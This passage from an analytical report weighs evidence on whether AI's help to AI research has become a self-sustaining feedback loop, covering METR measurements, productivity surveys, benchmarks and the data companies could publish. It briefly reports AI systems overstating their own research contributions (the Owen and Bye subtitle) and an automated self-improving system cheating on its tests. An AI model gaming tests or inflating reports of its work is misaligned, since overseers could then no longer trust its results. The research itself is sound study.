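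The feedback loop can double the pace of progress without making acceleration self-sustaining. Let k be the strength of the loop, so that acceleration is self-sustaining when k is above 1. The equations of Cunningham and colleagues imply that if k stays constant and below 1, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1−k) times what it would be without the loop, so a k of 0.5 doubles it. Progress then stays at the new pace as long as outside inputs keep growing as before, and slows if they stop growing.

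The estimates of the loop's strength therefore imply different speeds, which METR's measurement can help to test.

| Estimate | Implied k | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, five to ten times too weak | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| Staff gains count for a third, 3% per ECI point | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| METR's doubling, with AI's part put at 1.7 times | 0.41 | 1.7 times |
| Original calibration, 9% per ECI point | 0.56 | 2.3 times |

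If METR is right, the feedback loop at Anthropic is about twice as strong as the top of Naam's range, but still well below the threshold. Naam's estimate is consistent with only the bottom of METR's range.

This reading assumes that the pace has settled, which is doubtful after a single year of change. If k is above 1, the pace would keep rising, and a doubling would be only an early stage of that rise. METR looked for shortages of compute, data and ideas and found none that seemed likely to stop the acceleration within a year. According to Rodriguez, METR could not rule out much faster progress within six months.

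The newest productivity figures do not resolve this. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% per point, productivity doubles in about five points. Taken at face value, the answers therefore put the loop over the threshold if the newer model scores less than five points above Mythos 5. If staff gains again count for only a third, the newer model's lead would have to be less than two points. These figures are also self-reported and have the same faults as the fourfold figure.

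### Trends that outsiders can follow

The public ECI trend shows no comparable acceleration. Epoch AI calculated in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra 13 months later, or about 16 points a year.

The steady trend does not contradict METR's result, because a company that starts behind can accelerate without moving the frontier. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier ones, and METR accepts that the company may partly have been catching up. The public index also omits unreleased models. Still, the trend is evidence against the whole industry having doubled its pace by September. It doesn't show that the feedback loop is weak, because companies may need more and more help from AI just to keep a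 steady pace as ideas get harder to find.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post attributes the change mainly to reinforcement learning, which was using a rapidly growing share of companies' compute, and predicts that growth will slow once that share is large. The faster trend also began while AI was still of little use to researchers, so it is poor evidence of a feedback loop.

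The latest time horizons cannot show whether growth has slowed or sped up, because METR has too few tasks long enough for the best models to fail often. Claude Mythos Preview did so well that METR could only put its horizon at "at least" 16 hours, as quoted by Anthropic. The true figure could be 17 hours or 70, which would imply very different trends. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the difficulty of measurement as one of its two main findings.

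### Tests of AI doing research

Direct tests show less progress than the companies' figures suggest. One example is the two rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the experiment's research questions gave a similar result.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) tests whether AI can invent a new method. Owen and Bye gave agents a problem that a recent paper had solved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. None of the models had seen the paper. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", warns companies that let AI systems rate their own contributions. So far the test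 covers only one invention, which may have been unusually hard or easy to find.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) covers much more of AI research. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, from choosing training data to designing model architectures. Each task starts from a working baseline, and the score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that a submission closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and an agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 71% of the gap to 100%. In December the strongest of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks.

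Recursive self-improvement has arrived in the broad sense used here, although Yi and Gosai conclude that it has not. Their results are evidence that it cannot yet continue without people. The strength of that evidence depends on how people would score on the same tasks. The best possible result can be 100% accuracy or zero loss (no prediction error), but no language model could predict ordinary text with zero loss. If the pretraining tasks use zero loss as the best possible result, 6.2% might be respectable.

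None of these tests measures whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. The closest result in Huxiu's survey comes from AIDE², a system that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. The improvements carried over to tasks it had not seen, and it cheated on its tests less often. But nobody has shown that the later versions were better than the earlier ones at producing further improvements, which the feedback loop requires.

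### Measurements that would settle the question

The clearest sign of self-sustaining acceleration would be a rate of progress that keeps rising after researchers subtract the effect of more staff, chips and money. A single doubling of that rate is not enough. If a company made what used to be a year's progress in six months, then in four, then in two and a half, that would be strong evidence, provided its staff, chips and money had hardly grown.

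A company could also test successive AI systems as researchers. It would give each system the same starting model, compute and time, and measure how much the system improved that model. Rising gains per ECI point would show that the loop is strengthening, and gains above the threshold over several generations would show that it can sustain itself. The company could instead randomly assign research teams to an older or newer AI model. Staff who refuse to work without AI might accept this, since both groups would have AI.

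Cunningham and colleagues list the data that they would need from AI companies, and the table gives the most important items.

| Quantity | What is public | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from about 3 to 10 times a year, with poor data since 2024 | Training compute of each new model |
| Human research labour | Total staff grew two- to threefold a year at leading companies | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
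| Compute for experiments | Estimates for a few companies, such as OpenAI in 2024 | Spending by research area and year |
| Compute for AI researchers | No spending figures | Spending by research area and year |
| Total research budget | Estimates of compute spending from public filings, without a series over time | Annual totals, with an index of prices |
| AI's effect on research | Surveys, counts of code and benchmark scores | Trials of better models, and the share of technical advances that AI produced |

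The most serious gap in the data for the calibration is the share of the budget spent on AI researchers. Without it, nobody can calculate how fast total research effort is growing, so outsiders cannot tell whether recent progress comes from higher returns or from much more AI labour. Knowing this share would also help to estimate how strongly better models raise research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues had to solve for.

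The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November also discusses what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. McCandlish's objection to publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up applies much less to these quantities, such as the fraction of Anthropic's research budget that goes to AI labour. A rival that learned this fraction would know how heavily Anthropic relies on AI labour, but not which of Anthropic's methods work.
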